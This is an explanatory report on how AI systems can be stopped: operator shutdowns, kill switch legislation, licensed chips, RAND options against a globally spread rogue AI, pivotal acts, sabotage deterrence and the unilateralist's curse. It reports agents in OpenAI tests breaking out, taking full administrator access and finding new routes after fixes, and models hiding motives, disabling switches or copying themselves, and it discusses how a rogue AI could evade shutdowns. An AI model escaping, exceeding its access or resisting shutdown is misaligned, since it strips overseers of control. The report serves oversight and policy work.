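The simplest step is to end the agent's process (the running program). This takes seconds, but anything the agent has started elsewhere keeps running. Revoking its credentials, such as passwords and access keys, shuts it out of other services but leaves it running. Disconnecting the machine from the network preserves it for investigators. Cutting the power stops everything on the machine, including other people's work, and may erase evidence held in memory.

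If an agent's model runs on another company's computers, cutting the agent's connection to the model also stops the agent. In August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advised organisations to make sure they can halt their agents immediately, if necessary by restricting both the agents' network access and their contact with the model, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

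Much of the NCSC's advice is about preparation. Each agent should have its own identity, so that staff can cut off one agent without locking out the rest. Its credentials should expire quickly in case nobody remembers to revoke them. A named person should be responsible for the agent's operation. The NCSC also warns organisations not to rely only on the safeguards built into a model. It plans to replace this interim advice with formal guidance.

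Partial fixes can fail even when the operator controls all the machines. Before OpenAI restarted its tests in July, its security team removed exposed credentials, blocked one known route to greater access and rebuilt the service that the agents had taken over, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents still found other ways out. Revoking an agent's credentials does not remove its ability to obtain more.

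OpenAI went much further after discovering its role in the attack on Hugging Face. It quarantined the weights of the model that was mainly responsible and paused some of the training of its latest models. In late August, its largest planned training run of that type was still on hold. OpenAI says this caused significant costs and delays to its research, but the incident did not affect its products. Customers had never had access to the quarantined model.

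### Thirty minutes to rule out a false alarm

OpenAI's on-call staff could have stopped the tests in June but decided not to. For the most severe alerts, the company now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. They no longer need proof of a crisis before they stop something. OpenAI is also setting clearer rules about who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it.

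The rule will cause some unnecessary pauses. Whether they are worthwhile depends on three quantities: the probability p that an alert is real, the harm H that a pause would prevent, and the cost C of pausing. On average, pausing is better if

pH > C, or equivalently p > C/H.

Suppose a pause wastes $50,000 of computing and staff time, and a real incident would do $10 million of damage. Staff should then pause whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds 0.5%, although nearly all alerts at that level would be false. If hospitals rely on the model, a pause might also harm patients, so the threshold would be much higher than for a laboratory test.

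Half an hour is also long enough for an AI to do a lot. On the busiest day of the attack on Hugging Face, the agents averaged about 160 recorded actions every 30 minutes. OpenAI aims eventually to have severe alerts trigger a shutdown without human involvement. This would remove the delay, but a false alarm would then stop the work before anyone had checked the alert.

These shutdown methods help only if something raises an alert, and monitoring misses some misbehaviour. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it was not running them on the tests that led to the July attack. It believes its current system would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI used what it learned from the attack to improve its monitoring, so an unfamiliar attack would be a harder test.

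### Orders from a government

If an operator cannot or will not stop its AI, a government may be able to force a shutdown. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department suspended access worldwide to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to AI Central's *Thinking Outside the Box*. It used its existing powers over exports, not a law written for the purpose. One government could cut off users in every country because it had power over the company that controlled access to the models.

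Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, consider export law an awkward tool for this job. On 23 July they introduced a bill in the House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model from running, cut off particular users or all of them, and shut the system down. The bill covers systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop, that the company offers to others, and that earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year.

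The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown or a milder measure after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that one of four things had happened:

- The system interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It concealed its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
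- It did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The last condition can be met without any damage, so the government could act early. It is also so broad that a customer service agent that kept giving unauthorised refunds might meet it, although the bill says any order must be proportionate.

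A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had complied, which officials would then check. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and a failure to answer would count as a refusal. The company could also appeal to a federal court.

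Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. A company that only just qualified, with $500 million in annual revenue from its model, would earn about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum fine would be ruinous. A company earning $50 billion a year would take in about $137 million a day and might decide to pay. The government could also ask a court to intervene.

The bill might not have covered the attack that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems offered to third parties. The July attack began in a test and mainly involved an unreleased model. Lawyers could argue about whether agents are still in a test once they have broken into another company, but a law meant for emergencies should not leave that question open.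 Open-weight models are another gap, since an order to the developer would not shut down downloaded copies.

On 26 November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the new members take their seats in January.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require every advanced model sold in the United States to have a kill switch, which only the developer could use. Kennedy asked the Senate to fast-track the bill on 16 September, but fast-tracking required every senator's consent and Senator Rand Paul objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

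The Frontier Act, another House bill with sponsors from both parties, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", which could include work on a model that hasn't been released. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) also describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would have the US standards agency develop ways to find, identify and control agents. This is a more modest step than a kill switch, but nobody can order an agent's owner to stop it without knowing who the owner is.

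California has moved more slowly. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom asked officials to study a kill switch for frontier models, with an independent organisation regularly checking that it works. The order did not require companies to install one. Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down completely, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*.

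The officials' report, published in November, recommends letting the state halt a model when there is compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the immediate danger had passed. The power is meant for when a company refuses to act, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The recommendations have no legal force, but state legislators can introduce bills based on them from 7 December.

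The prospects for a federal law are uncertain. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, thinks there may be enough support in the new Congress to pass kill switch legislation over a presidential veto (*A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). An override takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Even if every Democrat voted to override, 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives would have to join them.

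### Who should press the switch

Kennedy leaves the switch with companies, presumably because they know their systems best and can act within minutes. But a company that withdraws its main product loses revenue and customers, so it has a motive to wait. A government has less to lose commercially but may learn of an incident too late. Lieu's bill would give companies 15 days to report an incident, and the attack on Hugging Face lasted four and a half days. California's advisers want companies to report critical incidents within 48 hours, by which time that attack was almost half over.

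A government might also misuse the power, for instance to punish a company that criticised it. Appeals and a duty to use the mildest effective measure make this harder. But a court would often hear the case only after the shutdown, and rivals could take the company's customers in the meantime.

When Senator Paul blocked Kennedy's bill, he asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Lieu's bill partly addresses this by applying only to very large companies. Doctors would not need their own switch, but their software might still stop working if it used a model the government had shut down. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raises the same concern about businesses that depend on these models.

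The bill's best answer is a graduated response. The bill tells the Secretary to consider requiring companies to be able to slow a model down, disable one of its capabilities, or move the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. If the hospital's software can switch to last year's model, shutting down this year's model does much less harm. That lowers C in the formula, and with it the threshold for acting, so people will be more willing to act on uncertain evidence. However, the earlier model has to be safe, and the hospital has to have tested the switch in advance.

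The switch could become a target. A criminal who gained control of it could take down a service that millions of people use. The AI might also attack the switch. According to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*, capable models can hide their motives, disable the switch or copy themselves elsewhere, and researchers have already caught models trying all three.

An off switch should not depend on software that the AI can change. In July, OpenAI's agents gained full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters, so they might have been able to disable a switch that ran only on that cluster. A separate way to cut the network or power would be harder for them to reach. Operators also need to test the switch, since one that nobody has used may not work when it is needed.

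### Chips that need a licence to run

A government order works only if somebody obeys it. Some researchers have proposed AI chips that would shut down, or become too slow for large AI models, unless they regularly received a new licence. The licence would be a short message, cryptographically signed by the issuer, that let the chip run for a set time or perform a set amount of computation.

This off switch would stop a chip when a message failed to arrive, whereas an ordinary one has to reach the machine. An AI therefore could not keep the chip running by cutting its internet connection. The issuer could also stop smuggled chips abroad without knowing where they were. The same kind of hardware might separately help countries verify a treaty.

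The delay before licences expire could be serious. If licences lasted 30 days and expired evenly over the month, half the chips would still be running 15 days after the issuer stopped renewing them. Daily licences would allow a much faster shutdown, but a fault at the issuer could then shut down data centres around the world within a day. The issuer would also need to know which chips the rogue AI was using, or refuse licences to everyone.

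Using licensed chips as a global off switch is still only a proposal. Most chips already in use would lack the feature, and replacing them would take years. Small models can run on ordinary devices that no such scheme is likely to cover. Foreign buyers may refuse chips that another government could disable. The signing keys would be a valuable target because a thief could use them to license any chip in the scheme.

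### What is left if the AI has spread around the world

An operator's switch, a shutdown order and a chip licence all depend on somebody controlling the hardware. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, considered what the United States could do if that control were lost. He examined an internet shutdown, AI tools that fight a rogue AI, and an electromagnetic pulse. He chose these options because they might have a global effect and the United States could conceivably use them alone and at short notice.

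Vermeer assumes an extreme case in which the AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and can keep running without people to maintain its machines. The authorities have concluded that it is likely to cause an imminent catastrophe. No AI system in the 2026 incidents came close to this. Vermeer leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, and attempts to deter or persuade the AI, though he thinks both would probably be important in a real response.

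### Shutting down the internet

An internet shutdown would be meant to stop the AI from copying itself to new machines and to keep its copies from working together. The internet has no central switch, but Vermeer considers three ways of disrupting it, which responders could combine.

One way to shut down most of the internet is to interfere with routing, the system by which networks exchange information about where to send traffic. A small number of very large companies carry traffic between the rest, and if all of them withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But the United States would need to control nearly all of these companies at the same time, and most of them are probably outside the country. Automatic monitoring might also detect the change and reverse it. Even if the shutdown worked, a capable AI might set up other routes through machines it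 already controlled.

Another option is to disable the domain name system, which translates names such as those Hutchins registered into the numerical addresses that computers use. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of this system, through nearly 2,000 copies around the world. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Vermeer considers this the more feasible option because the other three countries are American allies.

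All 12 organisations would have to take part, so the shutdown would fail if even one did not. If each had an independent 95% chance of complying in time, a figure invented for illustration, the chance that all 12 would comply is about 54% (0.95^12). Many other servers keep temporary copies of the information, so most lookups might continue to work for about a day. The larger problem is that an AI could store the numerical addresses and do without the names, which exist for people's convenience.

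The last way is to disconnect the physical links. There are more than 1,500 internet exchange points, where networks connect to one another, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and Vermeer considers it impossible in the time available. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables might disrupt most traffic, but satellites, private cables and connections within countries would still carry some.

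A partial shutdown that reduced internet speeds might seriously slow an AI's spread while doing little to stop existing copies from coordinating. The larger Qwen model in Palisade's experiment takes up about 119 gigabytes, so copying it over a poor connection of 10 megabits per second would take about 26 hours. Sending a page of text instructions over the same connection would take a small fraction of a second.

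Under all three methods, any copy with its own weights and computing power would keep running. People would have to find and remove such copies without the internet, while coping with disruption to banking, traffic control, emergency services and industrial systems. Vermeer therefore sees an internet shutdown as a way to contain a rogue AI, not to eradicate it.

### AI that hunts AI

A hunter-killer AI would spread from machine to machine, finding and deleting copies of the rogue AI. Vermeer also considers "digital vermin", an idea from his RAND colleague Edward Geist. These simpler self-copying programs would use up computing power to leave less for the rogue. They would not need to understand or even find the rogue, but they would also take computing power from the machines' owners.

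Both the rogue AI and an AI built to hunt it would have to break into computers and stay there. Vermeer assumes such a hunter could be built, because anyone facing a rogue AI with those skills could presumably build another. The harder problem is to make the hunter strong enough to win while keeping it under human control. The rogue may escape if the hunter must wait for permission before each step, but a hunter that can choose its own targets and change its own methods has much of the freedom that made the rogue dangerous. Vermeer suspects that strength and control may be incompatible here.

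The hunter would have an important advantage in computing power, since it could have whole data centres while the rogue might have to rely on captured devices. If capability depends mainly on computing power, the hunter might win even under strict limits. This is plausible, but the rogue would only need to hide, and more computing power might not be enough to find it.

Simple arithmetic shows how good the hunter would have to be. Suppose the number of rogue copies grows by 50% each day, after which the hunter removes a fraction r of them. The number of copies is then multiplied each day by

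1.5 × (1 − r).

The outbreak shrinks only if the hunter removes more than a third of the copies each day. If it removes 30% a day, the number of copies still doubles in about two weeks. If it removes 40%, 1,000 copies fall to less than one in about 66 days. These figures are invented, and they are optimistic for the hunter because they assume that the last copies are as easy to find as the first.

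Slowing the rogue's spread would help a lot. If the copies grew by only 10% a day, a hunter that removed 30% would finish in about 27 days. Vermeer similarly suggests combining the methods, deploying AI tools first and then shutting down the internet to limit the rogue's movement. But the hunter needs the network too, so a shutdown that came too early would trap it on the wrong machines.

A safe hunter would also need its own off switch, or people might have to deal with two rogue systems instead of one. Vermeer notes that the rogue system could discover a switch built into the digital vermin and use it against them. He treats that switch as optional, since the clean-up could wait in a desperate enough crisis. In any less desperate crisis, releasing a self-copying program with no off switch would be indefensible.

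### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear explosion in space produces an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden high voltages in wires and electronics on the ground. Few other methods would let one country damage computers over such a wide area so quickly. Vermeer treats this method as a last resort and concludes that it is probably not viable.

A single burst can affect more than a million square kilometres, but the pulse would be strong over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland. Covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 bursts. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take about 150 bursts. Fewer would be enough to target a known set of data centres, but responders who knew where the AI was could cut the power there instead.

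Even a strong electromagnetic pulse might leave the AI's computers intact. Ordinary building materials weaken a pulse, and a windowless building with metal siding reduces its strength to about a tenth, so large data centres may be well protected. Nobody can be sure how much damage a pulse would do without setting one off. The electrical grid is probably more vulnerable, so a pulse might cut off the AI's power supply, along with everybody else's.

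An attack would therefore make sense only if it hurt the AI more than it hurt humanity. An AI with shielded machines or good backups could recover, while people would have lost the electricity, communications and computers they needed to fight it.

The greatest danger is retaliation, because an American attack on other nuclear powers' infrastructure would look to them exactly like the start of a nuclear war. The United States would have to convince them beforehand that it was not, while asking them to accept severe damage at home. Vermeer selected this option because one state could carry it out alone, but doing so without the consent of others would be extremely dangerous.

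### How far Vermeer's conclusions go

Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools are unlikely to offer a reliable way to stop an AI that has spread around the world, although AI tools look somewhat more promising than the alternatives. Vermeer also concludes that countries and companies should plan and coordinate before a crisis, because there would be no time to start from scratch during one, and that preventing such a crisis is extremely important because there may be no effective remedy.

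The paper is a preliminary study of three options, and Vermeer says others deserve attention. He set aside high-powered microwave weapons and physical attacks on power stations and computing facilities after a brief look suggested they would be hard to use on a global scale. His assessment of AI tools is speculative because nobody has built a hunter-killer AI like the one he describes.

His case for coordination is also partly indirect. He shows that one country acting alone would probably fail, but he does not test whether a group of countries would succeed. Cooperation would clearly help with some obstacles, such as gaining control of foreign network companies or reassuring other nuclear powers. It would not reveal where the hidden copies were, or make a hunter-killer AI both obedient and strong enough to win.

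The best time by far to stop a dangerous AI is before it spreads, even if someone eventually builds a tool that can hunt down its copies. While the AI is still confined to its operator's machines, the operator can stop it with little disruption to anyone else. Shutting down the internet would cause worldwide disruption and still leave copies to find.

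## One actor acting for everyone: pivotal acts, sabotage and the risk of error

There may be no reliable way to stop a dangerous AI once it has spread around the world, which makes it appealing for a single actor to prevent anyone from building one. A company with a powerful AI of its own might disable every rival project, or a state might sabotage another state's. Either would be acting to protect everyone without asking them, and could be wrong that such a drastic step was necessary. The more people who can each take that step, the more likely it is that at least one of them will misjudge the need for it.

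### Pivotal acts

A pivotal act is an action by one actor, usually with the help of advanced AI, that prevents anyone from building a catastrophic AI afterwards. The idea is mainly associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, quotes Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin* at length. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. For Yudkowsky, an act is pivotal if it would prevent any other AGI from destroying the world.

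Suppose one laboratory builds an aligned AGI, one that does what its developers intend. A less careful laboratory could still build an unaligned one six months later, and an open-source group might do so six months after that. If either unaligned system could kill everyone, the first laboratory's success protects people only if that laboratory also stops the others. Yudkowsky's example of an act that would stop them is to "burn all GPUs", the chips that most advanced AI runs on. He thinks using an AI to improve public debate would not stop anyone.

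Yudkowsky also argues that there is no "pivotal weak act", meaning something that an AI too weak to be dangerous could do to stop everyone else's AGI, and that people could not already do without the AI. Nobody in his community has named one, and he thinks this is because none exists. If he is right, anyone attempting a pivotal act has to trust an AI powerful enough to cause the catastrophe the act is meant to prevent.

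Critch accepts this and concludes that nobody should try it alone. He thinks the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out, because companies that learn a competitor intends to destroy their hardware will fear it and hurry to build AGI first, perhaps to carry out pivotal acts of their own.

The plan would also be bad for the team. The laboratory would have to hire people willing to violate other companies' property and other countries' borders, and such people might do the same to their employer. Critch imagines a developer sneaking the AI out on a thumb drive to pursue their own idea of the greater good. As the team grew, its members would have more reason to distrust one another. Once they had a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it before a competitor could stop them, just when they most needed to be careful.

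These predictions about how people would behave have little direct evidence behind them. Critch himself wrote in 2022 that no successful AGI laboratory was planning a pivotal act on its own. The prediction about racing is the most convincing, because even a company that isn't paranoid could react badly to a threat against its data centres. Keeping the plan secret might avoid that reaction, but it would worsen the distrust inside the laboratory.

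### A process shared among institutions

Critch's alternative is a pivotal process, in which many institutions each contribute part of the change. He imagines an "AI immune system" that makes the internet far more secure and includes a network of non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse emitters to disable any hardware that appeared to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one laboratory imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if some states and companies designed the emitters and others installed them in their own territory. The change would then come piece by piece, and nobody would have to fear that a single laboratory was about to transform the world.

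Critch does not object to emergency tools for destroying hardware, as long as someone other than AI developers builds them. He thinks a developer that discovers an alarming capability should demonstrate it to influential outsiders, who could then press for regulation.

In a comment on Critch's post, Yudkowsky asked who would control the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. "I said 'burn all GPUs' to be frank about these things being scary," he wrote. Other readers doubted that the system would work. Software complex enough to recognise a rogue AI is probably complex enough for the AI to hack, and a false alarm could destroy hardware in Russia or China.

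The replies greatly weaken the case for the immune system, but do less to weaken the case for sharing the work. A forceful process can still be safer than a pivotal act, because its supporters have to persuade several institutions, any of which may spot a mistake. Time is the harder problem, since negotiations between dozens of governments might well be too slow if an unaligned AGI could follow the first aligned one within a year.

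Events in 2026 partly support Critch. Lieu and Moran introduced their kill switch bill two days after OpenAI admitted its role in the July attack, but Congress had not passed it four months later.

Yudkowsky also proposed an international moratorium on frontier AI development in a 2023 Time article, as described in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). He said that the signatories should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Such a strike would be as violent as burning GPUs, but the signatories would be enforcing a rule they had announced in advance, which makes it closer to Critch's process than to a laboratory acting by surprise.

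### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that states will attack each other's AI projects even without a treaty, and that this could keep the peace. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate.

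They start from what a state would fear if a rival were close to superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every domain. The rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the AI, and everyone might die if it didn't. Either outcome would threaten the state's survival, so the state has a reason to stop the project early.

To do that, the state has to watch its rival's chips, data centres and researchers. The main warning sign would be an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AIs do AI research without human involvement. The state also has to tell the rival which projects it will not tolerate. If the rival goes ahead anyway, the state can respond with increasingly severe measures:

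1. Covert sabotage, such as interfering with the training of a model.
2. Open cyberattacks.
3. Physical strikes on data centres.
4. Wider hostilities against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The milder measures give the rival a chance to back down. If every state expects others to wreck a bid for superintelligence before it succeeds, each has little reason to attempt one. Hendrycks and his co-authors also want states to discuss these limits with each other, accept inspections, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

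Despite the name, MAIM works differently from nuclear deterrence, which depends on retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a simple model to explain why retaliation would not stabilise a race to AGI. Suppose a nuclear first strike costs I to carry out. With probability π it succeeds and brings a gain of V, and otherwise the enemy retaliates and does damage D. The strike is worthwhile only if

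V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

If I is 1, D is 100 and the strike has a 50% chance of success, the gain must be greater than 102. If the chance is only 10%, the gain must be greater than 910. A country whose weapons would survive an attack can therefore wait safely. According to the paper, waiting is not safe in a race to AGI, because the winner would be too powerful to retaliate against, and a winner that lost control of its AI would ruin the loser too. The threat therefore has to work before the rival builds AGI.

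The political scientist James Fearon doubts that the winner would be so powerful. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI is unlikely to make a country confident that it could destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear forces. The opponent can use decoys and move its launchers unpredictably, and the attacker cannot rehearse the attack. If Fearon is right, a country that loses the race can still protect itself from invasion, and has much less reason to bomb anyone's data centres.

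But leaders may not believe this. Karl Mueller of RAND points out in the same collection that their beliefs about AGI matter more to stability than the facts do. A government that wrongly thought it was about to lose everything might attack. Mueller also suggests that China might prefer to let the United States go first and then copy it, in which case it would have no interest in sabotage.

### What a rival can see

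MAIM depends on each side knowing roughly how far the other has progressed. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that chips and data centres are an unreliable guide to progress. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials partly because better algorithms had let the company use much less infrastructure than its American competitors. Conversely, if China stockpiled advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, the United States might mistake this for a bid for superintelligence.

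Even good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one in 50 suspicious projects is a real bid for superintelligence, and spies recognise 90% of the real bids but also raise the alarm over 10% of the harmless projects. Only about 16% of the alarms would be real, so a state that attacked after every alarm would usually attack a harmless project.

MIRI adds that developers often cannot predict what their next model will be able to do, and that a model can gain abilities after training. A foreign government would find this even harder to judge. Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

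In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that a recursion would probably take months or years, which leaves time to notice it. They also deny that deterrence needs precise limits. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested them by taking down the power grid. This is a fair point about vague threats, but everyone would notice if the grid went down, whereas a government might not notice that a rival had fully automated its AI research.

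### Attribution and dispersal

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, compare MAIM with nuclear deterrence and find that it lacks most of what made nuclear deterrence effective. For example, a country usually knows who has fired missiles at it, but an AI attack could be harder to trace because the AI could imitate another country's coding style or use a swarm of agents with no obvious operator.

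Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can discourage a project whether or not anyone knows who the saboteur is. That is true if the aim is only to make the project fail. But they also describe early attacks as messages that a line has been crossed, and an anonymous attack conveys this poorly, because the target might think its own software was faulty or blame the wrong country. Hugging Face guessed wrong about what kind of model was behind the July intrusion, even though it had records of thousands of the agents' actions.

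Sabotage also has to do enough damage. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can go back to an earlier copy after an attack. MIRI notes that even Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. Wildeford and Delaney add that a country can rebuild its data centres or spread training across many sites.

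Sabotage that only delays a project may not deter anyone. Suppose a project needs 24 months of work, and every six months a rival destroys three months of progress. The project would still finish after 42 months. To stop it, each attack would have to destroy at least six months of progress. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept making progress. These exercises are only weak evidence because people invented the scenarios, but they are consistent with the calculation above.

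Hendrycks and Khoja think today's projects are more fragile than this. The largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide underground easily, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. But defences can improve, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very hard to hack or sabotage, MAIM would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

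MAIM therefore requires states to leave some of their most valuable computers open to attack. One of MAIM's defenders, in a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggests that states might agree to this for the sake of stability. American security specialists want nearly the opposite. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls for a national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging American AI, and describes the lack of one as a significant gap. Better security would also help keep frontier models away from criminals, so a government would find it hard to argue against.

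### The danger of escalation

A country that attacks a data centre may start a war. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and if the United States expects this, it will not take their threats seriously.

Most governments also regard training AI as normal and bombing data centres as an outrage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to change their view as they understand the danger better. They also argue that critics blame MAIM for risks that come from the AI race itself. A frightened state with poor information might attack whether or not anyone had written about MAIM, and agreed limits could make an attack less likely. This is probably the best argument for MAIM, and it supports something much closer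 to a negotiated agreement than to one state acting alone.

Other proposals try to make attacks less attractive. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) suggests mutual restraint and reassurance instead of threats of preventive war. MIRI wants to keep deterrence but set the limits much earlier, for example on the concentration of chips in data centres. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge a model's abilities, but earlier limits would delay some of AI's benefits.

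MAIM could at best deter governments and companies. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) points out that threats may not deter an AI that has already escaped, because it may not fear punishment or have anything a state could threaten.

### The unilateralist's curse

Anyone who carries out a pivotal act or attacks a data centre has to judge that the world will be better for it. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show how such judgements can go wrong even if everyone involved means well, in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*.

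In their model, N actors can each take some step alone, and each wants to do so only if it would benefit everyone. The step has a true value V*, which is negative if it would do harm. Nobody can see V* directly. Each actor sees V* + d, where d is a random error, and acts if the total is positive. If F(x) is the chance that an error is no greater than x, the chance that a given actor wrongly approves a harmful step is

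p = 1 − F(−V*).

Suppose the step is harmful and each actor has a 5% chance of misjudging it. If ten actors judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The most optimistic actor decides for everyone, even if all ten are sensible and their average estimate is close to the truth. Auction winners often overpay for the same reason.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that splitting uranium atoms could set off an enormously powerful chain reaction, and at first he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which led to Britain's bomb project. He later decided he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and his co-authors do not say whether he was wrong to speak. A developer who rushes ahead for fear of a rival could easily overestimate the threat in the same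 way.

The curse also applies when one actor can block something good. If ten governments must all approve a beneficial treaty, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the treaty has about a 40% chance of failing. Requiring everyone's consent protects against rash action but makes useful agreements harder to reach.

Bostrom and his co-authors propose a principle of conformity, which says that people in this position should become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the curse. They can share their evidence, demand a larger expected benefit before acting, or leave the decision to a group.

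Requiring a larger expected benefit before acting can help even if the actors never speak to each other. In one of the paper's examples, both the true values and the errors in the actors' estimates follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Four actors do best if each acts only when their estimate is above 1, rather than above 0. If the true value is −1, this rule lowers the chance that someone acts from about 50% to 9%. The actors also sometimes miss a good opportunity, because if the true value is 1, the chance that someone acts falls from almost 100% to 94%.

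People can leave a decision to a group and still disagree with it. The paper's slogan for this is "comply in action, defy in thought". In 1974, American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA so that they could discuss its safety together, and the pause held until they agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following year. When people cannot hold a vote, they can imagine one and act only if they think most of the others would approve.

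The table shows what happens when a step needs approval from several of ten actors. In this example, the actors judge independently. Each has a 5% chance of approving a harmful step and, because emergencies are hard to recognise, only a 20% chance of approving a necessary one. Both percentages are invented.

| How many must agree | Chance that a harmful step goes ahead | Chance that a necessary step goes ahead |
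|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 89% |
| 2 | 9% | 62% |
| 3 | 1% | 32% |
| 6 | Less than 0.001% | 0.6% |

A second opinion prevents most mistaken actions. A majority vote prevents nearly all of them, but it also prevents nearly all the necessary ones. It would do much better if most people recognised an emergency. The second opinion also has to be independent, because a colleague who has read the same alarming memo and has the same fears adds little.

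### Whether the curse is real

Some critics say that the unilateralist's curse affects only people who fail to think it through. A person's decision to act makes a difference only if nobody else acts, in which case the others have probably all judged the step harmful. Suppose a step is as likely to be good as bad, and ten people each have a 75% chance of judging it correctly. Someone who favours it and learns that the other nine oppose it should put the chance that it is good at about 0.015%.

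But if everyone reasons this way and holds back, their inaction no longer shows what they think. The game-theoretic solution is for people who favour the step to take it only some of the time. With 15 people, each right 75% of the time, those who favour the step should take it about 15% of the time. A harmful step then goes ahead in about 43% of cases, compared with 99% if everyone follows their own judgement. A majority vote would get it wrong only about 2% of the time.

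So careful reasoning helps, but talking to the other actors helps far more. Few people who are convinced that an AI is about to kill everyone seem likely to roll dice to decide whether to sabotage it. Bostrom and his co-authors discuss the rational solution but doubt that real people can usually apply it.

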